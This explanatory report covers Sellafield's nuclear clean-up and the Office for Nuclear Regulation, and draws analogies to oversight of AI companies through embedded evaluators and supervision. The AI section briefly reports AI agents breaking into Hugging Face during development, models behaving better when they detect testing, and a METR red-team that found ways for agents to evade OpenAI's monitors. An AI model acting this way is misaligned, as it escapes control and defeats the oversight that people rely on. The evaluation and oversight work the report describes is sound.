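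Work at the cladding silo has since gone better. Euan Hutton, Sellafield Ltd's chief executive, told the Public Accounts Committee in March 2025 that the company had met its target of 18 containers for the year. The minimum for the following year was about 57, and he wanted 90. Workers can fill a container in about five hours, so most of the delay comes from bringing in empty containers and moving full ones into the store.

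Is that fast enough? The silo holds about 3,200 cubic metres of waste, and each box has a volume of 3 cubic metres. If workers could fill every box completely, they would need

3,200 ÷ 3 ≈ 1,070 boxes

The job would take 59 years at 18 boxes a year, 19 years at 57, and 12 years at 90. The agreed date for removing most of the waste is 2036. The company therefore needs to reach and sustain roughly the rate Hutton hopes for, and probably exceed it, because old cladding doesn't pack neatly into boxes.

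It is hard to say how much of this record, good or bad, is due to enabling regulation, because other things changed at about the same time. Until 2016 the NDA paid a private contractor to manage Sellafield, an arrangement that the National Audit Office considers unsuitable for such uncertain work. The NDA took direct control in April of that year, less than two years after ONR changed its approach, and either change could explain later improvements.

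Some of the progress also began too early for ONR to take credit for it. Most of the fuel was out of the Pile Fuel Storage Pond by March 2016, so that work must have been well under way before 2014. McFadden concedes that Sellafield Ltd had made some of the main engineering decisions at the cladding silo before the new approach existed.

The failures have other causes too, including the breakdowns and staff shortages that helped delay the milestones. Four major projects already under way in 2018 have since become £1.15 billion more expensive, and the National Audit Office blames £546 million of that on poor planning and poor work by contractors. It does not list slow decisions by ONR among its reasons for the retrieval shortfall. Either enabling regulation had removed that obstacle by then, or slow decisions had never been the main obstacle.

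Enabling regulation probably helped the company start sooner, because it dropped some requirements for permission and settled some arguments about standards. There is little evidence that it has sped up the removal itself. A regulator can reduce the delays it causes fairly quickly, but it can't repair the company's cranes or train its staff.

ONR reports that in the six months to March 2026, its inspectors examined equipment, people and processes at both silos and attended three of the five meetings of the board that makes decisions about them. They also visited a manufacturer of the steel boxes used at both silos, where ONR had earlier found problems with management and structural integrity. The inspectors judged that the firm had improved enough to close both issues, subject to some remaining actions. This seems a sensible use of a close relationship, since the operator can't empty a silo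 without sound boxes for the waste. But ONR's account doesn't include the number of boxes filled, so the public can't use it to check whether waste removal is speeding up, which is the first aim of ONR's strategy.

### Is ONR too close to Sellafield?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator puts the interests of the companies it oversees ahead of the public's. It can result from bribes, the hope of a better-paid job, or years of working on a hard problem with people one likes and respects. The first reason to worry about ONR is the goal it now shares with the company.

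A regulator that has promised to speed up a clean-up will share the blame if the work is slow, so it has a reason to present small gains as success. McFadden, who worked for ONR, wrote in 2020 that recent progress at the cladding silo was "testament to" the new approach, but the first waste did not come out until three years later. David Peattie, the NDA's chief executive, told MPs that the NDA works in "very close partnership" with ONR, an unusual way for a regulated organisation to describe its relationship with its inspectors.

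Still, this particular shared goal is fairly benign. Sellafield Ltd is trying to remove a danger to the public, and ONR would want that whatever its relationship with the company. The goal becomes a problem if inspectors overlook bad work for the sake of speed.

ONR also depends on what the company tells it. Staff at Sellafield file around 800 reports a week about anything out of the ordinary, and Hutton said 150 to 200 of these concern safety. Inspectors can't check them all, and they may never hear about an incident that the company fails to recognise as serious. In December 2025, ONR inspected how Sellafield Ltd deals with "high-potential events", incidents that could easily have been much worse. It found systemic weaknesses in how the company recognised such events and looked for their causes, and sent an enforcement letter the next month. In another case, the company had wrongly classed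 some safety-significant maintenance as ordinary and had not carried out 25 of the tasks.

Closer contact with the operator gives a regulator more information but makes it harder to stay independent. Inspectors who hear managers argue about a plan will learn things the finished document leaves out. They may then find it awkward to challenge a decision they watched the board make.

The government owns the site, pays for it and writes the law that ONR enforces. Four of the G6 organisations belong to the chain that owns, funds or runs Sellafield, and only two are regulators. If ONR demands something expensive, the state pays. Parliament made ONR legally independent partly to protect it from this kind of pressure, but its managers can still notice what ministers want.

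These are all reasons why ONR might be lenient. It is harder to tell whether it has been, because a regulator that lacks leverage can look a lot like one that the industry has captured. Both send letters and agree to later deadlines. But a captured regulator would probably be lenient with the company everywhere, whereas one that only lacks leverage at the silos would still be strict about faults that an order can fix.

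ONR does reasonably well on that test, as its fire safety enforcement and cyber security prosecution suggest. Its record on maintenance in the plutonium facilities is less reassuring. ONR sent a letter only after the fourth amber rating, although the company knows how to do maintenance and an improvement notice could have set a deadline. Lack of leverage explains most of ONR's gentleness at Sellafield, but perhaps not all of it.

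According to McFadden, ONR replies to this worry that enabling regulation leaves its powers intact and that it will still use them in proportion to the problem. Foreign regulators have also looked at how ONR works. In January 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, sent experts from seven countries to check what Britain had done since a full review in 2019. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) records that the team closed 19 of the 24 original recommendations and made four new ones. The team praised ONR's openness policy and the independent assessment ONR had commissioned of its own culture.

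Openness is a decent protection against capture, because outsiders can read the inspection records and complain. But the mission covered 15 British authorities, including several that deal with hospitals, and started from their self-assessment, so its findings are only indirect evidence about whether ONR is strict enough at Sellafield.

### Pressure to approve things faster

The government has since wanted nuclear regulators to move faster in general. In 2025 it set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. That November, the taskforce reported that nuclear regulation had become too complicated and too risk-averse. It made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to lead on decisions.

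Its main concern was the cost of new reactors, where the argument for speed is weaker than at Sellafield. A silo at Sellafield becomes more dangerous the longer work is delayed. An unbuilt reactor contains no radioactive material, so delaying it costs money and perhaps means burning more gas, but doesn't make the site less safe. Fewer procedures may well be right in both cases, but ONR would make a mistake if it became as willing to accept extra risk for the sake of speed with new buildings as it is with old ones.

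The government also has money at stake, since it is the largest shareholder in Sizewell C, a planned nuclear power station in Suffolk. A regulator can therefore come under pressure to be helpful even if it has not grown close to any company.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw an AI model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them, thinks this is far too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent it runs, and a tester who sees only the model learns nothing about these procedures.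 Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, made an early attempt at deeper access in February and March 2026, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

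In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited bank regulators who work inside the banks they supervise. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. The two companies have since given evaluators access on rather different terms.

Anthropic was the first AI developer to give outside evaluators access close to that of its own staff. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Other evaluators working with Anthropic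 get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a research group that studies model behaviour, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth organisation is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

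| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as the company's own risk team | Whatever each agreed assessment needs |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data | Confidential information, which can include the evidence for a finding |
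| Right to object | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo Research can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or there is other proof |

OpenAI's terms are clearly tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

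The rule about conversations may matter most. A worried engineer is often the first to know that something is wrong, but Apollo Research can't publish a finding that starts with that engineer unless OpenAI confirms it or there is separate evidence. Apollo Research can partly remedy this by announcing that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers would then at least know that a gap existed, which they usually can't learn from a company's own safety report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organization's right to explain the limits on its work essential to the deal.

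OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses one cause of capture more directly, with rules on declaring conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods generally make people wait before they move from overseeing a company to working for it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Even Anthropic's more generous terms depend on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Rules for accountants would probably bar some of METR's staff from auditing their friends' employer.

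Gyges is right about authority. METR can publish a damning report, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything, and no law obliges Anthropic to let METR stay afterwards. OpenAI's pilots end automatically after weeks or months. An ONR inspector, by contrast, holds a legal warrant, and Sellafield Ltd can't send inspectors home because it dislikes their findings. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody mentions it.

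Reviews that rely on the operator's cooperation can still be useful. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described three weeks of tests on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made this change without the threat of a fine.

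But more monitoring is fairly easy for a company to agree to. Suppose METR found that the only good remedy was to hold back a new model for six months while competitors released theirs. Publicity might be enough to make a company do that, but it would be a much harder test of a voluntary arrangement than any so far.

### Supervision with legal powers behind it

The usual alternative is to give a public body a permanent right to be present at the operator, as bank regulators have. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups. The teams could demand almost any document and question staff, and they received some figures daily. Peter Wills (2025) argues for similar supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, with powers to prohibit, delay, modify or undo the release of a model.

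The argument for continuous supervision is that AI companies change too quickly for occasional inspections. A company can train a new model, use it in its own research and find a serious fault in it between annual inspections. Fixed reporting rules also let a company concentrate on looking good on what it must report, which is harder when a supervisor can ask for anything. Because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, a government could afford a dedicated team for each.

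If a supervisor with formal powers asks why the monitors missed an agent and gets a vague answer, it can demand the logs. If the logs are alarming, it can order the company to stop using that agent until the monitors work. The company knows this from the start, so it has a reason to answer properly the first time. This is roughly why ONR can be informal with Sellafield Ltd about ordinary faults.

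Supervisors can be captured too, perhaps more easily, since they have wide discretion and keep much of what they learn secret. Bank regulators try to limit this by moving staff to a different bank every few years, comparing how several banks handle the same risk, and having colleagues from elsewhere check the work. An AI supervisor could do all three. Comparison looks especially useful, because a team that has seen how three companies monitor their agents will be less likely to believe a fourth that says something can't be done.

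Hiring may be the harder problem. The IAEA team found that some British authorities had too few staff to do their jobs, and that two could no longer carry out their full duties because they couldn't recruit or keep specialists. AI experts can earn far more in industry than in government. A government could address this by using organisations such as METR as its inspectors. The law would guarantee their access, and a public body would decide what to do about their findings. The EU already has part of this arrangement, because the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. The company can't refuse these experts, though they don't have to be based in its offices.

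Such a supervisor would still learn little about entrenchment if it only watched suppliers. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and in use inside the company. Nobody in OpenAI's offices can tell whether nurses at a particular hospital still know how to rank patients by hand, so someone has to visit the hospital to find out.

Sellafield Ltd's main job is to get rid of a hazard, so ONR can comfortably share its goal. An AI company's main job is to release and sell models, and a supervisor that adopted the goal of releasing them sooner would be captured almost by definition. Enabling regulation therefore seems a poor model for deciding whether to release a new system. It is much better suited to repairing a system that people already depend on. If a hospital's triage tool ranks children badly, the supplier, the hospital and the regulator all want it fixed soon, and requiring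 a full new approval for every change could leave the fault in place for months.

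## When is it right to accept more risk now for less risk later?

A repair can make a system more dangerous while it is under way. Emptying a decaying silo does this, and so does replacing a hospital's triage tool, because staff need some weeks to learn the new one. A regulator that allowed only changes that cut risk immediately would block both changes.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore compares whole courses of action over time. If the waste is left in place, the risk starts fairly low and keeps rising, while removing it raises the risk for some years and leaves almost none afterwards. The temporary rise can be worth accepting if removal carries less total risk than doing nothing. ONR states that it does not judge a short period of higher risk in isolation, but it expects the licensee to stay in control of the hazard throughout. Legal limits on workers' radiation doses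 still apply, however large the later benefit.

McFadden sketches two ways of removing the waste. One finishes sooner but pushes the risk to an intolerable peak, and the other takes longer but has a lower peak. He prefers the slower one because the faster one fails the ALARP test. But ONR accepts that a modest cut in risk made soon may do more good than a bigger cut that takes years.

ONR decides case by case, and its 2024 framework lists seven factors.

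| Factor | What ONR asks |
|---|---|
| Remaining risk | How far will the risk stay above ONR's targets? |
| Present danger | How much does the building threaten society if nobody acts? |
| Shortfall from good practice | How far does the proposed engineering fall below the usual standard? |
| Uncertainty | How well do people understand the danger, and would the plan cope with a surprise? |
| Time at risk | How long will the raised risk last? |
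| Equipment and procedures | How much does safety depend on people following instructions? |
| Overall justification | Does the later reduction make up for the rise? |

McFadden's 2020 version also lists short-term risk to workers and the public separately. ONR doesn't weight the items, so two competent inspectors could use the same list and disagree, as happened at the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo.

### Opening a silo full of argon

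The cladding silo holds graphite, magnesium, aluminium and other waste that burns, and some of it may catch fire by itself in air. The waste sat in air until the late 1990s, when operators began pumping in argon, a gas that keeps oxygen out. The argon has to keep flowing, and the building that holds it in is old. ONR fears a fire through the bulk of the waste, which could release a large amount of radioactivity beyond the site.

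Engineers built a separate platform beside the silo and went in through the side, because mounting heavy machinery on the weak roof was too risky. At each of the six openings, they removed a 4.5-tonne block of concrete and fitted an airtight door, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pile Fuel Cladding Doors*. This avoided loading the roof but made six holes in the walls that contained the argon and the radioactivity.

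The team limited the danger partly by rehearsing at a replica silo it built at Rosyth in Scotland. It practised in breathing apparatus, because argon can suffocate people. Sellafield Ltd also added an off-the-shelf fire detection system and a powder system for fighting metal fires. Both were quicker to install than systems designed specially for the silo would have been.

The openings involved a second trade-off. Planners had wanted to avoid lifting heavy loads by crane on such a crowded part of the site, next to other hazardous buildings. But the alternative would have given workers a significantly higher radiation dose, so the planners accepted the cranes and controlled each lift. In this case, at least, both risks fell largely on the same workers. The construction team completed more than 150 lifts, 40 of them highly complex.

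Large steel plates inside the silo, which had once steered falling waste into the compartments, blocked the retrieval crane. Sellafield Ltd chose to cut them up with water jets, although water reacts with some of the waste to produce hydrogen and good practice would have been to keep it out altogether. McFadden reports that waiting for another technique would have meant long delays, and nobody had a risk-free method. The contractors developed their equipment on a full-scale mock-up of the top of the silo, according to NS Energy. During the cutting, staff tracked how much water went in and sampled the gas, so that the hydrogen stayed below the concentration at which it can burn.

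The third choice was what to do with the waste once it was out. The usual order is to retrieve waste, make it chemically stable and then store it. But nobody knew exactly what was in the silo, so designing a treatment plant would have taken years. Sellafield Ltd decided to put the untreated waste straight into steel boxes, keep the boxes in a modern store and treat the contents later. The waste leaves the weak building sooner, but it stays flammable, and somebody will have to handle it again. Dividing it among boxes makes a fire less likely to spread. Staff also film the waste as it comes out, to help whoever designs the treatment. Before the work started, ONR found that the camera system wiped its recordings after 30 days, and made the company arrange to keep the useful ones.

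All three choices seem sensible, though most of the public information about them comes from ONR, Sellafield Ltd and its contractors, who had already agreed on those choices. The case for the boxes is the weakest, because using them postpones part of the problem without setting a date for solving it.

### A disagreement inside ONR

Opening the doors made it harder to keep oxygen out, so Sellafield Ltd asked to relax the silo's oxygen limit. ONR's specialists disagreed about this, and ONR put the permission on hold under a formal procedure for such disputes. A senior specialist reviewed the disagreement and recommended lifting the hold, according to ONR's *Agreement to commence active commissioning of the Pile Fuel Cladding Silos* (2022). But the reviewer wanted the safety case to make clear that oxygen above 5% was an abnormal condition that operators must respond to urgently. The reviewer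 also asked whether ONR had put enough people on such an important assessment.

ONR allowed the change in February 2020. It asked the company to report any oxygen reading above 5%, and later told the company to review the oxygen rule after filling the first twelve boxes. The dispute probably made the decision safer, because it turned a general tolerance for more oxygen into a specific figure, with an action for operators to take when readings reach it.

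In February 2022, ONR agreed that the company could open the doors and begin retrieval in stages. Operators would first open one door and check the gas without touching the waste. They would then move some of the waste around, and after that fill two boxes and keep them at the silo. Next they would fill ten more and send all twelve to a store. Regular retrieval would start only after that, and in only one of the six compartments. The company had to review the results of each stage before starting the next. If someone had misjudged the waste, the mistake would probably show up while only one door was open.

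### Thirty years at an imaginary silo

The comparison is easier to follow with numbers. These are invented and do not describe any building at Sellafield.

Suppose that a silo has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident this year if nobody touches it, and that decay adds 0.02 percentage points every year. Over 30 years, the yearly chances add up to

(30 × 0.1%) + 0.02% × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 29) = 3% + 8.7% = 11.7%

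Now suppose that engineers empty it in ten years. The risk jumps to 0.5% a year while they work and drops to 0.01% a year afterwards:

(10 × 0.5%) + (20 × 0.01%) = 5.2%

So removal more than halves the total, even though it multiplies the first year's risk by five. But this depends on how long the job takes. If it lasts T years, the two courses are equal when

0.5T + 0.01(30 − T) = 11.7

which gives a T of about 23. If removal takes longer than that, leaving the silo alone would have been safer over the 30 years.

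It also matters *when* the delay happens.

| Course of action | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Leave the silo alone | 11.7% |
| Start now and finish in 10 years | 5.2% |
| Wait 10 years, then finish in 10 | 7.0% |
| Start now and finish in 20 years | 10.1% |
| Start now and finish in 25 years | 12.6% |

A ten-year delay before anyone opens the silo adds 1.8 points to the risk, compared with 4.9 for the same delay afterwards. Rehearsing on a replica first can therefore be worth the delay if it shortens the removal. But after another ten years of decay, the building will be harder to empty. On these numbers, waiting is better than a slow start only if the risk during removal stays below about 0.8% a year.

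The last row has the odd consequence that a project can fail the test as a whole and still pass it at every later review, as long as each review covers only the risk still to come. Suppose the engineers expected to take ten years, but at the end of the tenth they find they need another 15. The whole job will now take 25 years, so with hindsight they shouldn't have started. But they should now carry on, because that adds about 7.6% over the remaining 20 years, whereas closing the silo up again and leaving it adds 9.8%, even if closing it fully restores the old level of risk.

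### What the sum leaves out

Adding up the yearly chances of an accident slightly overstates the chance of at least one, because it counts futures with several accidents more than once. The exact figures are 11.1% for leaving the silo alone and 5.1% for the ten-year removal, so the overstatement hardly matters here.

The size of the accident matters far more. The sum counts a fire in one box the same as a fire through the whole silo. If accidents during removal were usually small, removal would be an even better choice than it looks. But the comparison could reverse if disturbing the waste could ignite the whole compartment and the more likely accidents in an untouched silo were minor leaks. The flat 0.5% is also crude, since a nearly empty silo has less left to burn.

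The result also depends on the choice of 30 years. Over the first 18 years of the example, leaving the silo alone is safer, and removal comes out ahead only in year 19. A manager who expects to be in the job for five years, or a minister who expects two, will see only the years in which removal looks like a mistake. Over 50 years, removal would be safer even if it took all 50.

Cautious estimates can also mislead. Safety engineers usually assume the worst, which is sensible when checking whether a wall is strong enough. But if they double the estimated risk of removal to 1% a year as a precaution, the total rises from 5.2% to 10.2% and most of the case for acting disappears. ONR therefore recommends using best estimates for such comparisons, then testing what happens when the assumptions change. The tests also help to find "cliff edges", where a small error in one assumption makes the consequences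 far worse.

### How long will the silo stay open?

Sellafield Ltd cut the holes in 2017. At about that time, Nuclear Engineering International reported that better engineering had brought the first retrieval forward from an early estimate of 2023 to 2020, and that the team hoped for 2019. The retrieval equipment passed its tests in 2019, using no waste, but the store for the boxes was not ready. Later, the robot that bolts on the lids came loose from the floor. The first waste came out in August 2023, the year given in the early estimate.

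Those years were probably not very dangerous, because the new doors were shut and nobody was disturbing the waste. The delays since then matter more. In 2022, ONR expected the first compartment to take about two years, and gave two figures for the boxes it would fill, roughly 200 and roughly 400. By spring 2025, Sellafield Ltd had filled 19. The plan for the whole silo was about 2,200 boxes, which implies that each would be about half full. Filling them all would take 24 years at the 90 boxes a year that the company's chief executive has hoped for. The rate should rise, though, as more equipment is due for the other compartments.

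In its latest inspection, in 2026, ONR found that operations had improved and that merging the teams at the two silos had already helped. But it judged that long-term planning at the cladding silo "appears reactive" and is less developed than at the swarf silo. ONR also found it unclear how the company would run the work in future, and judged that its staff planning was not mature enough to support the retrieval programme.

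Opening the silo may still have been right. Nobody has published the yearly risks needed for the calculation above, and Sellafield Ltd can presumably shut a door and stop work if conditions get worse, which would lower the risk during a delay. ONR also expected a fire in the untouched waste to be very serious. But ONR approved the added risk expecting a fairly quick start, and the work has gone much more slowly. It would be reasonable to ask the company to redo the comparison using its actual rate of work.

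### Replacing a flawed AI system

Applying ONR's method to AI systems is an extrapolation, because ONR did not write it for software. Suppose a bank relies on an AI system to catch fraudulent payments, and the system misses one kind of scam. The bank could turn the system off immediately, keep using it, or replace it in stages while limiting the damage, for example by holding large payments to new recipients for a day.

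The following numbers are also invented. In the first month, 100 customers lose serious money to the scam, and the number grows by 10 a month as criminals learn what works. With no screening, 2,000 customers a month would lose money to fraud of every kind. Replacing the system takes six months. During that time, 250 customers a month lose money, even with the payment delays, because staff have to handle two sets of alerts and the new system still misses frauds that the old one caught. Once the new system works properly, the figure falls to 20 a month.

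| Course of action | First six months | Next 18 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it off tonight | 12,000 | 360 | 12,360 |
| Keep using it | 750 | 4,410 | 5,160 |
| Replace it by stages | 1,500 | 360 | 1,860 |

Replacing the system in stages is clearly best over two years. But after six months it will have harmed twice as many customers as doing nothing, and whoever approved it may have to justify the decision. The advantage disappears if the changeover takes more than about 20 months.

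That limit depends heavily on the scam getting worse. If losses stayed at 100 a month, the bank would have to finish within about eight months for the replacement to be worthwhile. A silo decays whatever anyone does, but a software fault may stay the same for years. The bank would therefore need evidence that the fault was getting worse before using this argument to accept much extra risk.

Most of the other inputs would be guesses as well. The bank probably has a fair idea of current losses, because customers complain. It can't know how staff would cope without the system unless they have tried working without it, or how bad the changeover will be until it begins. The new system's error rate would come from the supplier's tests or from another bank with different customers. As for the six months, the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, but that is only one case.

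A hospital would know even less. A patient whom a triage tool ranks too low may get worse in the waiting room without anyone linking this to the ranking. Hospitals also have a fourth option, which is to keep the old tool but restrict its use. In the earlier invented example, having nurses rank only the children by hand cut serious harm from three cases a month to one, or 24 over two years. If changing to a new tool caused five cases a month for six months, the changeover alone would cause 30. The hospital would then do better to keep the restricted old tool, as long as the nurses could keep ranking the children by hand.

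### Stopping a temporary risk from becoming permanent

A replacement project gives an organisation a very good excuse to keep using the old system. If the project falls behind, the organisation can argue at each review that stopping now would be worse than continuing, and as the 25-year silo shows, it may be right every time.

ONR has several rules against this. If a company argues that an old plant needs fewer improvements mainly because it will close soon, ONR accepts the argument only if the closing date is irrevocable. Even then, ONR does not normally accept it when the risk is unacceptably high. A company that postpones decommissioning must define how long the postponement will last, and its periodic reviews must look at least ten years ahead. It must also choose, in advance, warning signs that would appear early enough for it to act before the risk becomes unacceptable.

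A bank could adopt most of these. It could put an end date for the old system into its contract with the supplier, and decide beforehand what level of losses would trigger tighter limits on payments. It would need to hold reviews every month or two, since the whole changeover may take less than a year. Each review should compare the current forecast with the original one, so that any slippage from the planned six months stays visible. Someone other than the project's manager should approve any extension, and specialists who object should be able to hold up the decision, as ONR's did over the oxygen limit.

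The people who bear the extra risk may not be the ones who gain from it. At Sellafield, today's workers and neighbours take on risk partly for the benefit of people who will live nearby in 2060. At the bank, the losses during the changeover might fall mostly on elderly customers, while those who join the following year get the better system. Adding up the losses across everyone hides this difference. ONR partly guards against the problem by looking at the risk to the most exposed person as well as to society as a whole, and by considering vulnerable groups when it decides whether to enforce. The bank could report losses by group, set a ceiling on losses for the worst-affected group and repay anyone who loses money during the changeover. A hospital can't undo an injury by repaying the patient, so its ceiling should be much lower.

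The replacement may also be worse. Emptying a compartment of the silo removes the danger in it, but a new AI system has faults of its own, some of which won't appear until people rely on it. A system could easily pass a test that covers only the known scam and still be worse at everything else.

The stages at the silo are a good model for the bank. It could first run the new system beside the old one without acting on the new system's answers, which would expose customers to almost no extra risk. The new system could then handle payments for one branch, and later for several, but it would have to meet written targets before each step. The bank would keep the old system ready in case it needed to go back.

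That last safeguard conflicts with the fixed end date. If the new system fails its tests a month before the old one is due to be retired, the bank will want an extension and will have a strong case for it. It can avoid needing one only if it has a third way to operate, such as having staff check the riskiest payments by hand and hold the rest for a day. The bank would need to try out this fallback early in the changeover, while it can still return to the old system.

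## How can safety be judged when the records are poor?

To compare the risk of leaving a danger alone with the risk of removing it, a regulator needs figures for both. At Sellafield those figures are partly guesswork, because the people who filled the silos did not record everything they put in, and engineers can't easily inspect some parts of the old buildings. ONR still has to decide whether each job is safe enough to start.

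### A vacuum cleaner in the silo

Workers emptying the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo found a 1960s Electrolux vacuum cleaner. Staff had probably used it to clean up radioactive dust and then had nowhere else to put it. In Sellafield Ltd's *Sellafield’s ’locked vault’ gives up its nuclear secrets*, the company's chief operating officer, Roddy Miller, admits that nobody knows for sure what is in the silo, because staff "didn't keep accurate records in those days".

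Some unexpected items in old nuclear waste could be dangerous. Sellafield Ltd says that, besides swarf, the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo holds about 60,000 miscellaneous items, including pieces of enriched uranium fuel from experimental reactors. If enough of these pieces came together in the wrong arrangement, they could start a nuclear chain reaction (a criticality). The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority expects its waste figures to change as it learns more about what its sites hold (*Mission progress report 2025*, 2025).

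The condition of the site's equipment and buildings is uncertain too. Sellafield Ltd calls an asset "critical" if its failure could leave the company unable to manage a large amount of very hazardous material safely. The share of these assets it rated good or acceptable fell from 70% in September 2021 to 42% by March 2024, according to the National Audit Office.

Not all of that fall is real decay. The company had added some assets in poor condition to the critical list and removed some better ones. It had also marked down equipment that will be hard to support in future, even if it works now. But the 42% leaves out assets whose condition was missing from the central database, which were about 18% of the critical ones. Depending on what shape those are in, the true share could be anywhere between

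42% × 0.82 ≈ 34%, if none of them is good or acceptable

34% + 18% = 52%, if all of them are

Sellafield Ltd says it lacks the information for only 9% of critical assets, and that the other gaps in its records are information it had but had not entered. Less information is therefore missing than the records suggest, but a company that is behind on entering its data will find it harder to spot which building is about to cause problems.

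Nobody knows exactly how long these assets need to last, either. The company once planned to start moving waste to a permanent underground store in 2040. That store will not open until the 2050s at the earliest, so the temporary stores will have to last longer.

### What ONR accepted at the swarf silo

In April 2022, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allowed Sellafield Ltd to take the first waste out of the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo. ONR's *Magnox Swarf Storage Silo Retrievals Project* (2022) records what its inspectors accepted and shows how a company can build a safety case on patchy evidence.

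The company chose to start with compartment 10, where about nine metres of miscellaneous solid items lie on top of the sludge. This layer gives off little hydrogen when left alone, but disturbing it could release a lot more. The company didn't know how fast the gas would come out and couldn't control the rate, so it controlled the oxygen instead. Operators fill the space above the waste with nitrogen and stop digging if the oxygen level rises too far. Without enough oxygen, the hydrogen can't ignite, however much of it comes out.

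This is a good argument for a building with poor records because it barely depends on them. Its weakness is the company's assumption that the extra hydrogen would stop when the digging stopped. ONR's chemical engineering inspector accepted this except where an upturned bin of swarf lay close to the sludge, and nobody could rule out such a bin.

ONR dealt with other unknowns in several ways.

| What the company did not know | What ONR accepted | Accompanying limits or work |
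|---|---|---|
| How much enriched uranium people had tipped in | Pessimistic calculations that still left a large safety margin | Operators try to identify items as they come out, and record possible uranium containers |
| Whether cans in the waste held hydrogen | An embargo on one suspect type of can | Operators add no water to the waste skips and limit the sludge in them |
| Whether digging would make the leak worse | Evidence that the leaking part of the silo is structurally separate | The company continues its work on the leak |
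| How to treat the waste permanently | Storing it untreated for now, as at the cladding silo | Operators record what they see as they fill each skip |

The uranium calculations depend on the records more than they appear to. Sellafield Ltd concluded that a criticality was credible only if people had tipped in many pieces, or a few large ones, without recording them. The calculations allow for some error in the records but are less reassuring if the records are badly wrong, which is why ONR wanted operators to keep looking.

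Problems kept appearing until shortly before the start. In February 2022, the company told ONR that pumping too much water out could expose the pipes linking the compartments and let air into compartment 10. Tests confirmed the pump could do this. As a stopgap, whenever anyone was disturbing the waste, managers would cut power to a valve, lock the electrical panel and keep the keys.

In March, the company admitted that some of the fire protection it had promised to have in place before starting would not be finished in time. ONR at first found the case for going ahead too weak. It agreed to the start after the company supplied more evidence, added temporary precautions and promised to finish the work soon.

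The approval looks reasonable, given that the waste was in a building that could fail in an earthquake. But ONR noted that this stage added few automatic protections and relied heavily on operators, so much of the safety depends on people following instructions. Although a locked panel is a decent precaution for a few months, it would be a poor one over thirty years.

### Learning by starting

The company could not have found out exactly what was in compartment 10 through study alone. In slides from 2017, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority advised that "the best way to finish a job is to start it" and warned against theorising too much. Under this approach, known as "lead and learn", engineers start on a small part of the job and use what they find to plan the rest.

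It has already helped at the swarf silo, where early work showed that operators could safely pack more waste into each box than planners had assumed. The National Audit Office reports that the company therefore expects to need about 1,500 fewer boxes and finish around three and a half years sooner than it otherwise would.

By October 2025, the company had removed 70 tonnes of waste, all from compartment 10, and had dug a crater seven metres deep. Sellafield Ltd's *Sellafield’s most complex clean-up job reaches major milestone* explains that waste around the edges could suddenly collapse into the hole. Engineers had expected this and built a 1.4-tonne rake to pull the waste towards the middle. The rake had been designed years earlier, and it worked when they first used it on real waste.

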